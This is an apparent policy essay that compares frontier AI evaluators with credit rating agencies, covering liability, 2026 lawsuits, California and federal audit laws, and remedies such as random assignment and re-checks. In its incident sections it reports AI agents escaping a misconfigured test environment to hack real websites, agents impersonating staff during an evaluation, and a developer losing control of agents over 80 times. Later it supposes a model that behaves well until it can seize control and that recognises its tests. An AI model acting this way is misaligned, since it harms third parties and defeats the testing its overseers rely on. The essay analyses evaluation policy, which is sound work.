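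Andersen's collapse also made a repeat less likely. Scholl writes that governments have since deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left. The same reluctance could protect AI evaluators, as only a handful of organisations have the skills and security clearance to test an unreleased model. If METR alone made a terrible mistake, donors and developers could turn to Apollo Research or Transluce, and METR might collapse as Andersen did. If all of them missed the same danger because they used similar methods, they would be more likely to survive, as the rating agencies did after 2008.

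### A contained incident

Nearly everyone who could punish an evaluator survives a contained incident. Donors can stop giving, developers can hire another evaluator, victims can sue, and reporters can ask questions. This has already been partly tested in a case involving Irregular, the Israeli security firm that was called Pattern Labs when OpenAI first listed it as a tester.

In a typical test, Irregular tells a model that it is on an isolated computer and should attack a target. In mid-2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta turned out to have been online because Irregular had set up the isolation wrongly, and they broke into real systems. OpenAI's model hacked a website with the same name as its fictional target, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* Irregular's error was serious, though different from passing a dangerous model, and outsiders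 could trace it to the firm within weeks. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the firm declined in August to say whether other clients were affected. Google later disclosed an incident too.

Irregular's mistake had embarrassed its clients, but OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue to work with it, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure and said the fix took less than a day.

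The developers may have sensibly judged that a firm that misconfigures a test once will be careful next time. They may also have had few other testers to choose from. And blaming Irregular too loudly would have raised the question of why the developers had not noticed their own models reaching the internet. Experts told CNBC that monitoring could have caught this. Whatever the reason, the loss of business that Klein and Leffler rely on to punish a cheat did not quickly follow a widely known error.

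A second case was milder. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated staff during an outside evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The agents got no private data.

Incidents can also bring evaluators more work. OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors in the same week that California sued it over the Hugging Face attack, as ITPro reported. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. METR's reassurance in June about OpenAI's ability to catch misbehaviour looked doubtful within weeks, but the attack made METR more sought after. People frightened by an AI failure want more evaluation,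 and they have to get it from the existing evaluators.

### A large disaster that society survives

If an AI system instead caused thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, prosecutors, legislators and courts would decide what happened to the evaluator. Developers would be struggling to survive, and whether they renewed the evaluator's contract would hardly matter. Nothing on this scale has happened yet, but the legal actions of 2026 show whom officials pursue first.

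California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The number comes from OpenAI, which had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesman said the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

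The state also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 between them, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, for instance if it found that OpenAI had misled each of its users. But the court order and the loss of profits are the more serious threats.

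The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's main company and 100 unnamed parties. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that the unnamed parties are placeholders for anyone the state may add later. California could in principle add a contractor, but nothing suggests it has an evaluator in mind.

Others have taken legal action against developers too. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack, at least eight states have sued the company over harm to ChatGPT users, and British Columbia has sued it over a school shooting. A few days before California's lawsuit, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development. As of early December, nobody seems to have sued an AI evaluator over a wrong or careless evaluation,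 not even Irregular, whose error led models to break into strangers' computers.

The closest case is a lawsuit over secrecy. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies to make them disclose how the government tests frontier models before release, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Protect Democracy did not claim that any test was wrong. Such a claim would be hard to win, because American law generally bars people from suing the federal government for damages over a false or careless statement. If CAISI wrongly cleared a model, the public would have to punish its officials through Congress or at an election.

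Officials also started with the main culprits after 2008. JP Morgan agreed to pay $13 billion in 2013 and Bank of America more than $16 billion in 2014 to settle claims over mortgage securities, while S&P and Moody's together paid about $2.2 billion. Legal proceedings after a very large AI disaster could involve evaluators, partly because a developer on trial would have every reason to say that independent experts had checked its work.

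### When the evaluator can't pay

A court can take only what a defendant has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that someone whose assets are smaller than the harm he might cause takes too little care, because he treats the harm as no larger than his assets. He is also too willing to take up risky work, because other people bear part of the loss.

A hypothetical evaluator has $50 million and a 1% chance of missing a flaw that would cause $10 billion of damage. Another month of testing would cost it $1 million and cut that chance to 0.5%. The extra month is worth 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million to society. But if a court made the evaluator pay for any flaw it missed, it could pay no more than the $50 million it has, so the extra month would lower its expected damages by only 0.5% × $50 million = $250,000. An evaluator that cared only about money would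 skip the extra month.

Shavell found that the problem is smaller if courts punish only carelessness. An evaluator that did the extra month would then owe nothing even if it missed the flaw, while one that skipped it would expect to pay 1% × $50 million = $500,000, still less than the $1 million cost. The evaluator would need at least $100 million for this rule to make it careful, compared with $200 million under the first rule. METR's commitments of about $71 million would not reach either figure.

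Rating agencies had the same problem on a larger scale. Coffee writes that they had too little money to repay even a small percentage of the losses in structured finance. This was partly because one mistake in a model can spoil hundreds of ratings, whereas an auditor's mistake usually affects one company. He therefore wanted lawsuits to deter the agencies rather than compensate investors, with a cap on damages so that one judgment didn't destroy a business that the market needed. A cap would make little difference to an AI evaluator, which would run out of money long before damages reached any sensible limit.

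### A disaster with no recovery

If a disaster killed everyone or left a few people struggling to survive, nobody would sue an evaluator, withdraw its funding or write about its mistakes. In the inequality, m would be zero, so the expected penalty would be zero however much the evaluator valued its reputation. Raising the fine would not help, because no court would be left to collect it, so any deterrent would have to take effect before the disaster.

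Triple-A mortgage securities had a mild form of this problem. Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford called them "economic catastrophe bonds" in a 2009 paper because they were likely to fail only when the whole economy was in trouble. The worst rating errors therefore came to light when the government was busy rescuing banks and wanted the agencies to keep working.

An evaluator can't tell in advance how much harm a false pass will cause, so the average penalty over all possible outcomes is its deterrent. The numbers below are invented.

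| | Contained incident | Large disaster | No recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, if a missed flaw causes harm | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Harm | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Penalty for the evaluator | 10 | 40 | 0 |

The expected penalty is 0.9 × 10 + 0.09 × 40 = 12.6, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from contained incidents. The expected harm is about 10,091, and 99% of it comes from the outcome that carries no penalty. If the evaluator could turn every unrecoverable disaster into a contained incident, it would prevent almost all of the expected harm, but its expected penalty would rise slightly, from 12.6 to 12.7. Fear of punishment would therefore lead a selfish evaluator to spend its time on failures that are likely to embarrass it.

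### Who loses when an evaluation is wrong

Investors in mortgage securities lost their own money after relying on ratings they had seen, which gave them a motive to punish the agencies and grounds to sue. California's state pension fund, CalPERS, had put $1.3 billion into three triple-A funds that failed. It sued the agencies in 2009 and collected $125 million from S&P in 2015 and $130 million from Moody's in 2016. The settlements were poor compensation after so long, and few investors did as well.

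The victims of an AI failure may never have bought the model or read an evaluation of it. Hugging Face was not the customer for the OpenAI models that attacked it. The families in British Columbia's case might never have used ChatGPT. Someone who lost power after an AI-assisted attack on the grid would probably never have heard of METR, so they couldn't punish it by no longer using its reports.

Lawsuits over careless statements usually require the plaintiff to have relied on the statement. The Australian councils had no contract with S&P, but they had relied on its triple-A rating. A victim of an AI disaster who had not relied on the evaluator's statement would need a different argument, for example that the evaluator had taken on a duty to protect the public and carried it out carelessly. American courts sometimes accept this argument against safety inspectors. It would be easier to make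 against a licensed verifier, whose approval was supposed to keep the public safe, than against METR, which publicly denied being GPT-4's auditor.

After an AI disaster, far more people would be angry than ever owned a mortgage security, and they could vote even if they didn't read evaluations. But the public reacts to the harm, so it may blame the wrong evaluator.

### Would evaluators be careful anyway?

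An evaluator's staff would also be victims of a catastrophe, so they have a selfish reason to prevent one even if nobody survives to punish them. Analysts at the rating agencies had no such reason, because they could misrate a CDO without risking their lives. Still, each employee of an evaluator would bear only a tiny share of the total harm. Suppose a tester values her own life at $10 million, and skipping a dull week of checks raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in a million. The risk to herself is worth $10, which most people would pay to avoid a dull week. The same calculation for all eight billion people gives $80 billion.

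The fear of dying in a disaster would make an evaluator more careful only if she believed in the danger. Many METR staff took the job because they fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, and this probably makes them more careful than any penalty would. But Irregular's Lahav told a Bloomberg conference that AI was almost certain not to wipe out humanity this decade. If he is wrong, the fear of dying will not make him check more carefully. Lehman Brothers' employees owned a large part of the company and would lose heavily if it failed, but this didn't stop them from investing in mortgages that they thought were sound.

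More encouragingly, nearly all failures may be small, so evaluators would face many modest penalties long before a catastrophe. Small failures are common. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. If small and large failures have the same causes, as the Hugging Face attack suggests they can, an evaluator trying to avoid embarrassment will also look for the flaws that could lead to a catastrophe.

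The argument fails if the most dangerous flaws cause no small failures first. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to seize control would leave its evaluator with a clean record until then. The argument also depends on evaluators receiving the modest penalties, but in 2026 the subpoenas and lawsuits went to developers.

Finally, a small nonprofit is much easier to ruin than Moody's. Irregular has 35 to 45 staff and METR not many more, and neither could pay $864 million. If donors lost faith in METR, it could close within a year or two. For the organisation, s is higher than it was for the agencies, although Irregular has so far survived an error that made headlines around the world.

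The collapse of a firm is a weaker punishment for its staff, though. Most of Andersen's accountants found work elsewhere, many of them at the four firms that took over its clients. People who can test frontier models are scarcer than accountants, and the developers who compete for them pay more than METR does. A researcher whose evaluator closed after a scandal might feel ashamed, but might also move to a better-paid job.

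## Would audit laws and pooled funding make AI evaluation more or less like credit rating?

Rating agencies survived 2008 partly because many investors had to keep using ratings whatever they thought of them. In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy argued that an agency sells both information about a borrower and a "regulatory license", meaning better treatment under rules that refer to ratings. Several American laws and bills of 2026 would also give AI evaluators an official role, and some could create the same kind of licence.

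### How a rating became a permit

Suppose a bank bought $100 million of mortgage securities under the 2001 capital rule. It needed $8 million of its own capital to hold them if they were rated BBB, but only $1.6 million if they were rated AAA. If capital costs a bank 10 percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the higher rating saved it $640,000 a year, even if the rating was wrong and the bank knew it.

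Issuers were therefore buying permission as well as information, and demand for ratings no longer depended on their accuracy. Partnoy used this to explain why the agencies had become so profitable even though, in his view, their ratings gave the market little new information. The licence also kept rivals out, since most of the rules counted only ratings from SEC-recognised agencies. White notes that the SEC recognised only four more firms in the 25 years after 1975, and that mergers had reduced the total to three by the end of 2000.

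*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) separates the effect of regulatory permission to use a rating from the effect of the information in it. Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS), a Canadian agency, was already rating American companies when the SEC recognised it in February 2003. Recognition let investors use its grades to satisfy the rules but gave its analysts no new information about those companies. Bond yields then moved in the direction implied by the DBRS grades. A DBRS grade one notch better than the other agencies' grades lowered a company's borrowing cost by 0.39 percentage points, or $1.95 million a year on $500 million of debt.

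Kisgen and Strahan found that DBRS's high grades drove the effect of recognition on borrowing costs, and that the effect was larger near the line between investment grade and junk, where the rules matter most. Regulatory permission to use the ratings explains this pattern better than greater investor confidence in DBRS, which should have made its low grades raise borrowing costs about as much as its high grades lowered them.

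The licence cannot fully explain bad ratings, because corporate ratings had it too and stayed fairly accurate. Nor does it fully explain why the agencies kept their business, since Moody's revenue kept rising after Congress told federal regulators in 2010 to remove references to ratings from their rules. But the agencies lost only part of the licence, because foreign regulators, state insurance regulators and many funds' guidelines still relied on ratings.

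In the inequality for an honest rater, a licence raises g because a client that needs a pass will pay more for it and be angrier if it doesn't get one. The licence also lowers V, which counts only the income that depends on trust. If a rater earns 100 a year and 60 comes from clients who only need a rating to satisfy a rule, it would keep the 60 even if nobody believed its ratings, so only the other 40 counts towards V.

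### What a pass was worth before any law required one

Passing an evaluation matters to a developer only to the extent that failing would have led to a different outcome. The best evidence on what happens to developers that fail comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from the Belfer Center at Harvard. It covers 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The study classed 211 of these as evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, judged by the developers' own safety policies.

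The study found that companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met its test for significant risk. Governments did slightly better, with some policy response to 40 of the 211 findings, but only one involved binding action.

The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing. A company counted as responding only if it publicly documented a specific fix, such as a model change or an access restriction, and credited the finding that prompted it. A developer that fixed a flaw quietly, or announced the fix without saying who had found the problem, would be counted as having done nothing. Companies have legal and commercial reasons to be vague about these details. Still, if bad results rarely had visible consequences for developers, good results can't have brought them much more than favourable publicity.

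Developers therefore had much less reason to buy a false pass than banks had to buy a triple-A grade. This is somewhat reassuring about the integrity of past evaluations, but much less so about their usefulness.

Miranda Bogen, who founded the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks outside testers can't change what companies do "without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The obvious tools are powers to order fixes and delay releases. But any tool that makes a bad finding harmful to a developer also makes a good one valuable, which gives the developer a reason to pressure the evaluator. A government that wants evaluations to matter can't avoid this, but it can decide who can issue passing results and who pays the evaluators.

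### California's two laws

California has gone furthest in regulating evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, the private bodies that Freedman has campaigned for. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) then brought the deadlines forward to 1 May 2027 for the verification organisations' criteria and 1 December 2027 for the registry.

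The first version of SB 813, a California AI bill, would have given civil immunity for harm caused by any model that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). That would have been a pure regulatory licence. A later draft replaced the immunity with a presumption, which a victim could rebut, that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

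Suppose a developer faces a $500 million claim with a 40% chance of losing. Immunity would be worth $200 million. If a clean audit only persuades some jurors and lowers the chance of losing to 35%, it is worth $25 million. The legislature removed most of the licence, but $25 million is still much more than an audit is likely to cost. A friendly auditor would become more valuable if courts started to award large damages against AI developers, as the plaintiffs suing OpenAI hope.

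The clause refers to an audit having taken place but not to its result. A plaintiff could presumably use a damaging report against the developer, so a cautious company might avoid auditors likely to write one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's summary, says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but interprets it as letting courts treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

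Neither law obliges a developer to be audited. But from 1 January 2029, anyone who sells an audit needed to comply with California law will have to be on the registry, which gives registered auditors a protected market. Joining looks much easier than winning SEC recognition was. An auditor mostly has to supply its details, qualifications and operating procedures, and doesn't have to show that the market already trusts it. Newcomers could therefore get in, while would-be rivals to the rating agencies usually couldn't.

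AB 1405 also has stricter conflict rules than American rating agencies faced before 2008. An auditor may not accept an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not review its own earlier work, or use anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic looks like the sort of interest the first rule is meant to cover. But the rules apply only to audits that state law requires, and Faculty's work inside Anthropic is a private arrangement, so it might fall outside them.

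### What California's experts proposed in November

Newsom's order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether to place verification organisations inside the developers. The state's Government Operations Agency delivered them on time after consulting four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who, with Freedman, had argued for licensed verifiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes an 85-page report that covers, among other topics, making sure audits are accurate and more than regulatory theatre.

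The report proposes that the state set baseline safety standards and require large developers to undergo outside testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give state regulators their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state could revoke the licence of any organisation that lacked independence or expertise, and would consider having officials assign the evaluations.

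This plan would create the strongest licence effect of any of the private-auditor proposals. A developer would need a verifier to find that it met the state's standards, and the verifier would have designed the test, much as the SEC relied on the agencies' own methods. California's regulators, however, would see the full findings, could take away a licence, and might choose the verifier themselves. If legislators adopted the compulsory audits without those safeguards, they would come close to recreating the 2006 arrangement for ratings.

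None of it is binding. The legislature reconvenes on 7 December 2026, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". The statement CalMatters quotes doesn't mention who should assign auditors.

### Illinois, Congress and the White House

Illinois SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028. This requirement gives auditors an income whether or not anyone believes them, which is one half of Partnoy's argument. The other half, a reward for passing, exists only if an unfavorable audit restricts the developer or brings a penalty. Otherwise, developers would have to buy audits but would have little need to buy thorough ones, so the more likely problem is cheap, shallow audits.

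In 2021, New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of software used in hiring. The Center for Democracy and Technology considers the law too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much (*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, 2026). For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18. A missing audit didn't prove a violation, because employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their software.

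Matt O'Shaughnessy, one of the centre's policy experts, told Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum, and that their assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, thinks strong legal requirements stop companies from running tests for show. Both may be right, because a vague legal duty makes it easier to do the minimum or fake compliance than a demanding one does.

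The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrat Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is reworking it and may proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so a tougher California law would survive.

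The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Trahan would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the AI industry.

A rival bill, the American AI Security Act, would create a licence that no private body could sell. Introduced on 10 November, it would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, and release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and that the developer could go ahead if the agency missed the deadline. Developers could not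 shop for a more lenient agency, so the pressure would fall on officials and politicians instead. A short-staffed agency could also let a model through by running out of time.

The White House Accord provides for internal and external auditors, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) stresses that the accord is voluntary. It grants companies no licence, but a favourable audit under it would still help persuade legislators that a stricter law is unnecessary.

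| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Must developers be audited? | Does passing bring a legal benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law; rules due during 2027 | No | A small one, in lawsuits |
| California expert report | Recommendations that need legislation | Yes | Yes, permission to operate under state standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Only if failing has consequences |
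| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Yes, the largest developers | Only if failing has consequences |
| American AI Security Act | Bill in committee | A government review | Yes, permission to release |
| White House Accord | Signed in September | Promised, not required | No |

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Mathis and colleagues proposed in 2009 that issuers should pay a central platform, such as an exchange or clearing house, which would choose and pay the rating agency. The next year, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a similar proposal from Senator Al Franken, under which a board made up mostly of investors would have chosen the agency to give each new structured security its first rating. The final Dodd-Frank law replaced this with a study, which the SEC published in 2012 without endorsing the scheme. Assigned credit ratings therefore remain untested on any scale.

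The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, just as an issuer hires a rating agency. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They changed the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random.

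For those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants responded by cutting their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

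Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. The difference therefore can't be explained by the experiment attracting more honest people. It supports the view that whether an auditor reports truthfully depends heavily on who hires it and who checks it. The regulator later adopted random assignment across the state.

Because the researchers changed several things together, we can't tell from the results how much each one contributed. They also had a great advantage over anyone repeating the experiment on AI evaluators, because a second engineer with the same instrument could find out roughly how much particulate a chimney emitted. Two evaluators who disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer have no instrument that settles the question.

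### Assigning AI evaluators

Having the state assign evaluators would address the complaint they make most often. Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want developers to "let us back in". Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. If the state chose the evaluator and the developer had to admit it, the evaluator couldn't lose future access by annoying the developer.

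Scholl objects that random assignment would remove useful competition, but he expects verifiers to compete mainly on speed and cost, which weakens his objection. In Gujarat, competition for clients led auditors to report false numbers.

The objection to assignment is stronger for AI than it would be in Gujarat, where the methods for measuring smoke were settled. Methods for testing frontier models have to change with each generation, and an evaluator that gets a seventh of the work however well it performs has less reason to invent new ones. Random assignment is also awkward when evaluators specialise, because it could give Apollo a job better suited to Transluce.

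A government could keep some competition by assigning more work to evaluators with better records, having evaluators compete for grants to develop methods, or letting a developer choose between two or three evaluators that officials name. But a good record is hard to recognise, because thirty evaluations that find no faults are weak evidence of an evaluator's skill. Officials would do better to reward evaluators for finding real faults that others had missed, since an evaluator can demonstrate a fault, although this would also reward some exaggeration.

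### Pooled money

Who chooses an evaluator and who pays it are separate decisions. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compares AI audits to the bond-rating business and wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators. Anthropic also favours this in the long run. With pooled funding, the developer no longer pays its evaluator directly, but if it still chooses which evaluator to admit, an evaluator that displeases it can lose the work.

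If seven developers contribute equally to a voluntary pool, any one of them can also threaten to withdraw a seventh of its funding, and several might withdraw together after a year of harsh evaluations. A compulsory levy avoids this. American public companies already pay one, based on their size, to fund the board that oversees their auditors, and none can reduce its share by complaining about an inspection.

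California's expert report proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, so the surcharge would tax audits without creating a pool to fund them. If the state set it as a percentage of the fee, a thorough audit would incur more tax than a quick one.

### Flat fees

AI evaluation already has rules against paying evaluators according to their results, a remedy that rating agencies adopted only under pressure in 2008. OpenAI's company policy rules out such payment, and SB 813 forbids designated organisations to accept it, though they may still take market-rate fees from the developers they assess. These rules are worth having, but they would change very little for METR or Faculty, because fees are not the main source of pressure on either.

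### Letting unhired raters see the data

From 2010, the SEC tried to expose inflated ratings by amending its Rule 17g-5. A bank that hired an agency to rate a structured security had to post the information it gave that agency on a password-protected website, where other recognised agencies could see it and publish their own ratings. An agency that used the websites often had to rate at least a tenth of the deals it looked at. Agencies published very few of these unsolicited ratings. The rule gave them data but no income for rating the deals, and an agency that published a harsh unsolicited rating could expect little business from that bank.

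AI evaluators might use such a rule more than rating agencies have. METR doesn't need a client to examine something, because donors pay for its work, and Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share results so that others can judge their quality. Researchers who signed a September letter on evaluation standards also asked developers to give several groups the same access. Sharing the evidence is harder than it was for mortgages, because a loan file is a spreadsheet, while an unreleased model is a valuable and possibly dangerous secret. A developer could more easily share one evaluator's transcripts and test code with a second evaluator that had already passed its security checks. OpenAI could try this with the four assessors in its pilot.

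### Liability

Lawsuits seem to be the most direct way to penalize a false pass. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which made American rating agencies easier to sue, gives some evidence of how raters respond. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate ratings before and after the law. Afterwards, agencies gave lower ratings and issued more warnings about companies that didn't default, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The agencies seem to have protected themselves by being more pessimistic, which is easier than being more accurate.

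An AI evaluator would have even more reason than a rating agency to warn too often, since nobody can easily show that a warning was a false alarm. Evaluators could also refuse to sign anything, much as the agencies in July 2010 stopped letting issuers print their ratings. If a state required annual audits and exposed auditors to lawsuits that could bankrupt them, every competent evaluator might decline, and the state would have to either relax the liability or shut down the developers.

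### Which terms the remedies change

The effects are easier to compare using the unpaid evaluator from the earlier example, which gains 5 from a false pass and expects a penalty of 3.6. The numbers are invented. The last column shows the penalty for an error that leads to a catastrophe, after which only a fifth of the people who could have punished the evaluator can still do so (m = 0.2).

| Remedy | Term it changes | Gain from a false pass | Expected penalty | Penalty if m is 0.2 |
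|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Flat fee or pooled funding | g, but only the part that is a fee | 5 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Liability | s, from 0.8 to 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Data shared with another evaluator, which catches 1 in 20 false passes | q | 5 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| Random re-checks that catch 1 in 10 | q | 5 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| Assignment with guaranteed access | g | 1 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Assignment and re-checks | g and q | 1 | 6.8 | 4.2 |

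Liability adds little because an evaluator that already stands to lose 80% of what it has can lose only the other 20% in court. Assignment is enough for ordinary errors, and Scholl's objection would change that only if the loss of competition cut V from 50 to below about 14. Assignment alone is not enough for errors that lead to a catastrophe, because the penalty is 0.7 and the evaluator still has a gain of 1 from, for example, the hope of a job at the developer.

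Only re-checks and shared data change the last column much. They don't change m, and no rule about who pays, chooses or sues an evaluator could. Re-checks and shared data help by catching some errors before the model is released, while donors, courts and regulators are all still there. Re-checks also bring the penalty forward, which raises d, although the table leaves d unchanged.

All of this depends on the second team finding what the first one missed. If both use the same method and a model recognises both tests, the re-checks catch nothing and the penalty falls back to 0.7. The remedies also rely on the evaluator knowing that its pass is false. S&P's analysts kept their subprime grades too high for two years after the fees had stopped, and assigning them at random to different banks would not have taught them to value mortgages correctly.
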